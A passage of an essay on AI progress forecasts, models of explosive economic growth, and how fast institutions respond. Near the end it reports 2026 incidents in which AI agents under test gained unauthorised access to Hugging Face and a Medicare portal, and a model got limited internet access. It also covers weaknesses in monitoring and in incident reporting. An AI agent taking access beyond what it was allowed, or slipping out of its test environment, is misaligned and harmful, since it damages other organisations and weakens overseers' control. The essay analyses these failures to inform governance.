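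Outsiders can't examine these explanations properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may overstate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Some forecasters still changed their minds considerably. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees with the project and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people are overreacting to a few new points on a graph. His caution seems justified, because much of the evidence is secret and a second bend fits the rest well.

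METR published its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

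### What data would tell a curve from a bend

After one year, the horizon has grown 10-fold in the AI 2027 example and 8-fold under steady exponential growth. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single measured horizon. After two years, the horizon has grown 415-fold in the example and 64-fold under steady growth, a difference that could be detected even with a rough test.

That test would need extremely long tasks. A 64-fold increase from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would mean tasks that take a person two months, and a 415-fold increase would mean tasks that take more than a year. METR can't easily pay many people to spend a year on one task each. It could instead measure horizons at higher success rates, which are shorter, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and would be more sensitive to faulty ones.

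Monthly success rates from real work, like OpenAI's, are probably more practical. They would be most useful if they kept the same mix of tasks, included unreleased models with the dates they became available, and covered several success rates. If the doubling time fell in three or four successive periods at both the 50% and 80% success rates, a one-time speedup could no longer explain the trend. If it fell once and then stayed constant for a year or two, the superexponential forecast would look much less likely.

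The companies would also need to publish what they spent. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If each acceleration follows a jump in spending, doubling times can keep shrinking only as long as investors keep funding larger jumps.

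## A world economy growing by 30% a year

Explosive growth usually means that gross world product (GWP) grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, GWP would double every 2.6 years instead of every 20 years or so, and increase almost 14-fold in a decade. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, which made it about 34 times as large. At 30% a year, the world economy would grow by the same factor in under 14 years.

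The 30% threshold is a convention. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by 20–30% a year, and Davidson used 30% in his 2021 report. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count growth as explosive only if output rises at least 30% above its highest previous level, which excludes a rapid recovery from a disaster.

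AI companies' research could accelerate for years without making the world economy grow by 30% a year, because most of the economy is things like food, housing, transport and care. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on AI and robots doing ordinary work as well as research.

### Workers that money can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest part of their output in building more. Labour was accumulable too, until birth rates fell.

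When labour is scarce, adding machines helps less and less. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives the example of handing out laptops around the world. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually there is nobody left to use another. AI that could replace both the laptop and its user would remove this limit. More output would then fund more AI workers, who would produce more output and ideas, restoring the feedback loop that had broken.

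Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start with the extreme case in which machines can do everything people do:

output = A·K + B·L

K is the number of machines, L is the number of people, and A is how many new machines one machine can produce in a year. If A stays constant, output eventually grows at a steady rate:

growth rate = A × share of output invested − share of machines that wear out

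If people invest 30% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth of 30% requires an A of about 1.2, which means each machine must produce slightly more than its own cost every year. If technology also raises A at a constant rate, growth becomes double exponential. In either case, workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In their model, with no technological progress at all, growth exceeds 30% if the cost of a human-equivalent AI worker is below:

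$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

They calculated a cost of about $15,000 per worker from 2023 hardware prices and a common estimate of the brain's computation, 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy would have to invest about 20% of its output, which many countries already do. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But they estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would reduce the cost tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation is more convincing for office work than for building houses, because it leaves out robots' bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

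Research strengthens this loop. Suppose 1% more machines and AI workers raise output by β percent, and 1% more research eventually raises productivity by r percent. If both inputs grow with output, growth accelerates when:

β + r > 1

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom's team estimated an r of about 0.32, far below the estimates for software and chips, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. It should be close to 1, since doubling every factory and its workers would roughly double production. The model therefore predicts acceleration even though it fully accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

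If AI automates only research, however, Trammell and Korinek find that the same low r implies a rise in long-run productivity growth from a third of population growth to half of it. With population growing by 1% a year, that is an increase from 0.33% to 0.5%. On these figures, a permanent growth explosion requires automated production, though automating research could still cause a large temporary burst of progress, which might produce the machines that automate everything else.

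Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives his overall figure of more than 10%. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow as the number of researchers grows more slowly, so he also considers stagnation quite plausible.

### The argument from ignorance

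Davidson has another argument for people who distrust all growth models. The growth rate has risen greatly in the past, and nobody is sure why, so 120 years of steady growth don't rule out another increase. In Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. Each rate was unprecedented at the time, so it would be a mistake to dismiss 30% only because it has never happened.

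This is a good argument against a probability close to zero, but it doesn't support a high one. The oldest growth rates are very uncertain. The two tenfold increases took about 6,400 and 500 years, so someone who predicted each century that growth wouldn't rise tenfold in the next hundred years would almost always have been right. Expecting such a rise this century requires a specific reason, such as AI.

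Economists have given such growth lower probabilities than Davidson has. In a survey he reviewed, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers showed them only twentieth-century growth rates, didn't mention AI, and didn't ask about unlikely outcomes.

### One slow task in ten

The most important economic objection is that a few slow tasks could hold back everything else, as they can in partly automated research. Suppose a unit of output always takes 90 hours of work that AI can speed up and 10 hours that it can't, perhaps court hearings, safety inspections or nursing. If AI does the 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the total falls to 19 hours, and the same workforce produces 5.3 times as much. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, output rises 9.2-fold. If AI does it instantly and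 for free, output rises tenfold, and no improvement in AI can raise it further.

Even the tenfold increase requires people to move from the automated tasks to the slow ones. If they can't do the slow tasks, output doesn't rise at all.

But a tenfold limit doesn't by itself prevent explosive growth. A tenfold rise over eight years is growth of 33% a year, and over 30 years it is 8% a year.

The limit is also higher if tasks can partly replace one another. For example, if nursing stays expensive, hospitals may spend more on sensors and machines that let each nurse look after more patients. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If f is the share of tasks that AI can't do, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula can be written as:

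largest increase in output = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can't do | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 400 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |

As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears because no task is essential any more. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which would allow enormous increases. These estimates may be too high for this purpose. Jones and Tonetti point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that the measured ease of replacing labour with capital also reflects machines taking over new tasks, which is different from one task replacing another.

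All the figures in the table assume unlimited AI workers. According to Trammell and Korinek, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, it would match the US labour force of 165 million in a little over three years, which is still far from unlimited.

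### When automation keeps advancing

AI may also take over some of the remaining tasks. Each time the share of slow tasks halves, the limit on output doubles in the example with fixed proportions and quadruples with σ at 0.5. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output can therefore grow exponentially. With σ at 0.5 and plentiful machines, 30% growth requires AI to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year.

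An economy could automate steadily for decades and see most of the growth at the end, when few tasks remain. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, with σ still at 0.5. Output grows by 2% in the first year, and by 4% when half of the tasks remain. It grows by 23% in the year when the remaining share falls from 10% to 9%, and by 56% when it falls from 5% to 4%.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines improve much faster than people do, so the main gain comes from using them for more tasks.

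In a simulation where AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, after the last slow tasks disappear. These results are preliminary, and the researchers identified the tasks automated in each year by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

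In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only when AI can do the vast majority of such tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Jones also has income becoming infinite in 2060, which suggests that the two disagree more about when the last slow tasks will disappear than about what would follow.

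### Slow adoption, regulation and human services

If full automation raised output 10,000-fold at a steady rate over 80 years, growth would be only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years would pass, at the slowest, between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. The same increase over that period would mean growth of 26% to 36% a year. If output rose only 100-fold in those 30 to 40 years, growth would be 12% to 17%. Their conclusion that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth therefore depends on a very large total increase, or on most of the increase coming at the end.

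Governments could cause such delays deliberately by restricting the training of large models, requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limiting the use of copyrighted data. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to slow AI without stopping it, much as arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because the economic and military rewards for ignoring them would be so large. Better algorithms would also make advanced AI cheaper to train and the rules harder to enforce.

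They compare this to Britain's attempts to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers got both out. This example shows that bans can be evaded, but it is less useful for judging how much they slow the spread of technology. A delay of a few decades could be enough to keep growth below 30%.

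AI systems may also remain too unreliable to work without human checks. If this leaves a quarter of tasks to people and σ is only 1/3, output can rise at most eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth, but they consider both numbers pessimistic.

People may also prefer to get some services from other people, however good AI becomes. Chess fans still watch human players, although computers are much stronger. Korinek expects lasting demand for people in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Erdil and Besiroglu think this preference applies to about 5–10% of current tasks, and with σ at 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of thousands.

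But the share of spending on human services could grow as everything else gets cheaper. Measured growth weights each product by its share of spending. Suppose human services make up 90% of spending and grow by 2% a year, while everything that machines produce doubles every year. Measured output then grows by only about 12%, and GWP would not reflect the explosion in factories, computers and weapons. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that such an explosion would still matter.

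### Land, energy and the size of a burst

Physical limits will eventually end growth. Karnofsky calculated that 2% annual growth for about 8,200 years would increase output by a factor of more than 10^70. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy larger than today's.

Limits to growth rule out ordinary growth forever as firmly as explosive growth forever, but they don't rule out a large burst. At 30% a year, output rises a thousandfold in 26 years, compared with about 350 years at 2%. So the relevant limits are those people would reach within a few decades.

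People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. If energy use rises in proportion to output, capturing 1% of that sunlight would allow output to grow 50-fold, which takes 15 years at 30% a year. Land is a tighter constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If buildings and roads covered a tenth of habitable land and output per square kilometre stayed the same, output could rise less than sevenfold, which takes about seven years. Using land and energy more efficiently would extend both periods.

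A limited resource can also slow growth long before it runs out. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, machines do all the work, but land and other natural resources still earn a fixed share of income. The economy's long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by that share. With a share of 5%, slightly above today's, the economy grows by 30% a year if technology improves by 1.5% a year. Without AI, the same rate of improvement gives growth of about 2.2%. But if the growing economy pushed the resource share up to 20%, growth would fall to 7.5%.

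New factories, power stations and chips also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so 30% would only be double that record. But China was mostly copying technology that already existed elsewhere, which the richest countries can't do.

They also used history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since the farming era began, with one new bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold again. They lowered this figure after looking at particular resources. That is reasonable, but an estimate based on one bottleneck is very imprecise, and they may have missed a resource that would limit growth.

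### Nine objections together

Erdil and Besiroglu judged nine objections separately, assuming AI that can do most or all of the work people do.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
| --- | --- |
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Unlikely |
| AI that doesn't reliably do what people want | Unlikely |
| Growth missing from official statistics | Unlikely |
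| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human services | Very unlikely |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu still put the overall chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, given such AI. That is consistent with thinking each objection is unlikely to be right, because small chances add up. If nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 61%. The actual combined chance is lower because the objections aren't independent. Several depend on how easily tasks can replace one another, and very capable AI might find ways around many obstacles at once. Erdil and Besiroglu consider any probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low.

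Davidson also thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth, though he says he spent very little time on this question. The two reports aren't independent evidence, because Open Philanthropy published one and supported the other, and both rely on the same family of growth models.

Samuel Hammond criticises that reliance in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He calls both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods. In the simplest growth models, growth fades if returns are slightly below 1, and output goes to infinity if they are slightly above. He thinks the explosion follows trivially from assuming that AI workers can multiply without limit.

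This objection is too strong, because in the models with research, growth accelerates for any β above 0.68, which is a wide range. Constant growth is the outcome that needs a precise value. However, Hammond also argues that r wouldn't stay at 0.32 if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold. This is much harder to answer, since economists measured r while research was growing by a few percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that they are using the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

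Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one industry apply to the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza ever more efficiently, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help with those. He thinks people can only consume so much. That may constrain growth in the long run, but most of the world is very far from the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would usually raise output by more than a factor of ten without any new technology.

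Hammond expects a fast but temporary speed-up from AI, and finds it hard to imagine sustained 30% growth. He thinks today's institutions couldn't survive even a fraction of that pace.

### No acceleration in the data so far

Economic statistics up to 2025 show no sign of explosive growth. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) puts US growth in 2025 at 2.4% and growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) at 1%. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek report that one of them had updated an earlier search for signs of an economic singularity and found that growth wasn't rising and information technology wasn't taking over the capital stock. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little evidence of machines multiplying rapidly.

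Davidson wrote in 2021 that the absence of such signs was a reason to doubt explosive growth within the next couple of decades. Trammell and Korinek think it is weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in research, because that kind would give little warning. A fast-growing sector also adds little to total output while it is small. US spending on information processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, less than 2% of the economy. If a sector of that size grew by 50% a year, it would add only one percentage point to total growth at first.

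### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked directly about the connection between AI progress and growth in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The participants were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the summary republished by beSpacific.

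The median participant in every group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. This is only slightly above official long-run forecasts of about 1.7%, even though most participants expected significant progress in AI by 2030.

Participants also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, complete years of research in months or days, and operate robots in any home or factory. They are also at least as cheap and reliable as people are today. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* compares the AI experts' growth forecasts for this scenario with the postwar boom, when the US economy grew by about 4% a year.

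| Forecast | Assumption about AI | US growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median economist | No particular scenario | 2.5% |
| Median economist | Rapid progress | 3.3% by 2030, 3.5% by 2050 |
| Median AI expert | Rapid progress | 3.7% by 2030, 5.3% by 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues as before | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones's fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor | The whole economy automates like the computer industry | 13% by 2040 |

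Even the AI experts' median is far below 30%. These forecasts are better evidence than the survey Davidson reviewed, because participants explicitly considered very capable AI. But a median is a poor guide to unlikely outcomes, and Karger and colleagues found that economists were much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario. The forecasts also cover only the United States and stop at 2050.

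The economists' figures for the rapid scenario are surprisingly low, given that AI in this scenario surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. They imply a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion implied by their forecasts that assume no particular scenario. In the example with fixed proportions, output rises by the same 25% if AI takes over just a fifth of the work and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining tasks.

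Several things could explain the difference. Companies may adopt AI slowly, and the scenario only requires AI to match human costs, not to be almost free. Economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, so some of the people AI replaces would stop working instead of moving to other tasks. But these obstacles would have to remain strong for two decades, even though companies could make enormous profits by removing them.

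Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. More progress on AI tests would therefore settle only a small part of their disagreement. It would help more to study how much output rises in companies and industries where AI already does most of the work, what the remaining people do there, and how quickly the last human tasks disappear.

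## Institutions under fast growth: the 2020 pandemic and the AI incidents of 2026

Hammond thinks today's institutions couldn't survive even a fraction of 30% growth. This is a version of the last step in the argument, that institutions can't adapt in time. This step doesn't depend on the size of the economy. Governments can fall behind a technology that accounts for a few percent of output, or behind growth that is only exponential.

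### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had all arrived by 1935. In their scenario, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

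A tenfold speedup would be dangerous if it applied only to technology. For the people in charge, it would be like living through the last century while awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. If everything had sped up, including people's thoughts, history would have taken the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that terms of office last for years, treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders need time to learn about a technology before they can make good decisions about it. Courts and parliaments have the same problem. During the three years it might take to pass a law, technology would change as much as it would have in 30 years at the old pace.

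They think AI will probably cause such an acceleration once it can do most research. Their calculation applies Jones's research equation to the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first rise 21.5-fold, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so research effort must grow by about 40% a year to maintain the pace, instead of today's 4%. Over a decade, the total increase is:

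21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about 10 million-fold in the decade after AI systems match human researchers. They calculate that this would produce over 300 years' worth of progress.

This argument doesn't depend on hyperbolic growth. The returns to research, r, are only about 0.3, and the conservative scenario has no software feedback loop. A reader can therefore reject every singularity described in the earlier sections and still expect a century of progress in a decade.

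The calculation is weakest where it assumes that thinking can replace experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that clinical trials and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. They also tried a version in which extra researchers help much less as their number grows. In that version, ten million times as much research makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. When they allow for that too, they say it is no longer clear that AI would deliver a century of progress in a decade.

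Ord's example of a constant tenfold speed-up in AI research doesn't need hyperbolic growth either. A four-month doubling time would become 12 days.

He thinks this would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. If each new model were a larger step beyond the last, people would also have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A three-month lead over a rival would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. METR estimated Anthropic's recent acceleration at a factor of 1.9, so a tenfold speed-up is still hypothetical.

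### Seventeen days in Italy

The early weeks of COVID-19 are an example of institutions failing to keep up with fast growth. On 21 February 2020, Italian authorities confirmed the first case of local transmission in Lombardy. The government announced a national lockdown 17 days later, on 9 March. That is very fast for a decision to close most of a country's shops and keep 60 million people at home, but if infections doubled every three days, they grew about 50-fold in that time.

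Italy's official death toll was 29 on 29 February, 463 on 9 March, 1,809 on 15 March and 4,825 on 21 March. It doubled every 2.3 days over the first interval, every 3 days over the second and about every 4 days over the third. Early counts missed many deaths, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that growth was already slower than exponential. Hospitals were overwhelmed anyway. Lombardy had about 720 intensive care beds before the epidemic, and by early April more than 1,300 COVID-19 patients there were in intensive care.

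The problem was worse because patients who needed intensive care typically reached it about two weeks after infection. With a three-day doubling time, infections grow 25-fold in two weeks, so a hospital that waited to act until its beds were full would already have many more patients on the way.

The measures then worked. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care across Italy peaked at about 4,000 on 3 April and fell to about 400 by early June. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall came from government orders and how much from people choosing to stay at home, but both were responses to the epidemic. People's choices had also ended the acceleration of world population growth by lowering birth rates, though this took decades instead of weeks.

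South Korea slowed its first large outbreak without a national lockdown. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, the country had created an emergency procedure for approving diagnostic tests. Because this procedure was already in place, it could approve its first COVID-19 test quickly, in early February 2020, before the outbreak took off.

Other procedures stayed slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's schedules delayed COVID-19 vaccines. The agency has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the key meeting on the first vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Even so, the agency authorised that vaccine within a year of the virus's discovery, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. Institutions can therefore speed up a great deal under pressure even if some of their procedures hardly change.

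The pandemic is an imperfect guide to AI. Staying at home slows the spread of a virus even if nobody understands the virus well. The closest equivalent for AI would be to stop training or using the most capable systems, which would require agreement from companies that profit from them and governments that compete with each other.

### Delays measured in doublings

For exponential growth, the effect of a delay depends only on how many doublings fit into it:

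growth during the response = 2^(response time / doubling time)

So a slow superexponential process can be much easier to manage than a fast exponential one. On the hyperbolic 1960 doomsday curve, population would have grown by less than 5% while a government spent three years passing a law, whereas the virus grew 50-fold in 17 days.

The shape of the curve still affects what institutions can learn from experience. A response that is fast enough today will be fast enough later if growth is exponential, but any fixed response time eventually becomes too slow if growth is hyperbolic. With B = 1, a quantity T years from its singularity grows by a factor of T/(T − R) during a response that takes R years. The table extends the first section's example of a law that takes three years.

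| Years left | Growth rate | Increase during the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 5% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 43% |
| 6 | 17% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 300% |

A government that had coped well for 40 years would have little evidence that its procedures were about to fail. It could protect itself by tracking the ratio of its response time to the doubling time, which changes well before the failures begin.

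### Two timetables from 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing or using for research gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The best-documented cases are an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table gives the number of days since each incident began.

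| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI has identified it | by 21 July (10 days) | by 12 August (54 days) |
| The affected organisation knows | by 16 July (5 days) | 11 September (84 days) |
| The public knows | 16 July (5 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, according to Mediafax's *Un model aflat în testare de OpenAI a compromis infrastructura*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July (Geo News, *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw*, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. Metz and Stone point out in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had noticed early warning signs by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, and that it accepted these could have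 prompted an earlier response.

Documents that the Australian government released in November give a more detailed timeline of the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but didn't notify the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency's security staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The government told the public on 24 September, Australian time, the date of SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

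OpenAI told the agency about the incident 83 days after it happened. The portal was removed on day 88, so the agency needed less than six days, including a weekend. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Most of the delay came from finding and reporting the incident. Passing laws faster wouldn't fix that unless the laws also changed what companies monitor and when they must report.

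The European Commission has a similar problem. On 6 November, 118 days after the Hugging Face attack began, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission had sent broader questions earlier, which Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possible next step.

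These delays aren't yet long compared with the pace of AI. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grew by a factor of about 1.6 in the 83 days before OpenAI notified Australia. With Ord's tenfold speed-up, it would have grown more than a hundredfold.

Failures in containing, monitoring and reporting on AI agents caused these events, not superexponential growth, and the same failures could have happened if AI had stopped improving in June. These are also a few prominent cases out of many, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Officials rated the Medicare incident as low-impact, with no sign that anyone's personal information was involved, and a slow response to a minor problem is weak evidence about how the same people would respond to an emergency. Still, the timetables show how long information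 can take to reach the people who need it, and that delay would matter much more if growth were faster.

### Sixteen months in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and supporting the police. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late.

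If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubles four times in 16 months. By the time the duties apply, AI systems might therefore complete tasks 16 times as long as when the duties were first due, such as 64 hours of work instead of four. The harm they do wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants does so in seconds, and the harm depends mostly on how many employers use it and whether anyone checks the results.

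The postponement is also weak evidence about how well the EU can govern the most capable models, because it didn't affect their developers' duties, which have applied since August 2025. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

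It is less clear whether these powers apply to the incidents of 2026. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, but the Hugging Face attack involved a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies if such a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If a company challenges that reading in court, settling the question could take several more doublings.

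### Quicker responses

Some decisions have taken days. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

An eleven-day pause is too short to slow AI progress much, since the length of tasks AI can complete grows by only about 6% in that time. The pause was more useful for finding and fixing security flaws. But outsiders don't know how complete the repairs were. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found other weaknesses in a separate review, and said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for those (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

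The pause was also voluntary. With a 12-day doubling time, a company that paused for 11 days would give up nearly a full doubling of progress, so the companies that most needed to pause would also have the strongest reason to keep going.

Governments have sometimes acted within months. The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. That day, the Commission used its powers under a different law to ask Apple, Google and Meta about such apps on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

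Australia planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027 (The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*). Even on that schedule, the law would pass roughly two doublings after the Medicare incident.

California and New York have set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia after recording the Medicare incident. These laws might not cover an incident that small, though, and because their deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, they wouldn't shorten the 54 days OpenAI may have taken to discover this one.

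### AI inside government

AI could also make institutions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to help officials check claims, make forecasts, design policies and negotiate agreements. In the Medicare case, faster detection could have saved the most time. People can't read billions of agent runs, but automated monitoring might have found the incident within hours.

The gain would be smaller where most of the time goes into steps that AI can't shorten. Suppose a law takes 24 months, half for research and drafting and half for consultation, negotiation and votes. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the law still takes about 13 months. Lawmakers could shorten the other half too, but consultation and debate help them notice mistakes and give people a chance to object.

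Governments may also be slow to adopt AI tools. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Approving secure versions and training staff take time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting before an emergency.

Besides faster responses, they suggest slowing the growth itself to lengthen the doubling time, for example with mandatory tests before release, though they think such rules would probably need international agreement. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability increases and compulsory pauses at certain levels.

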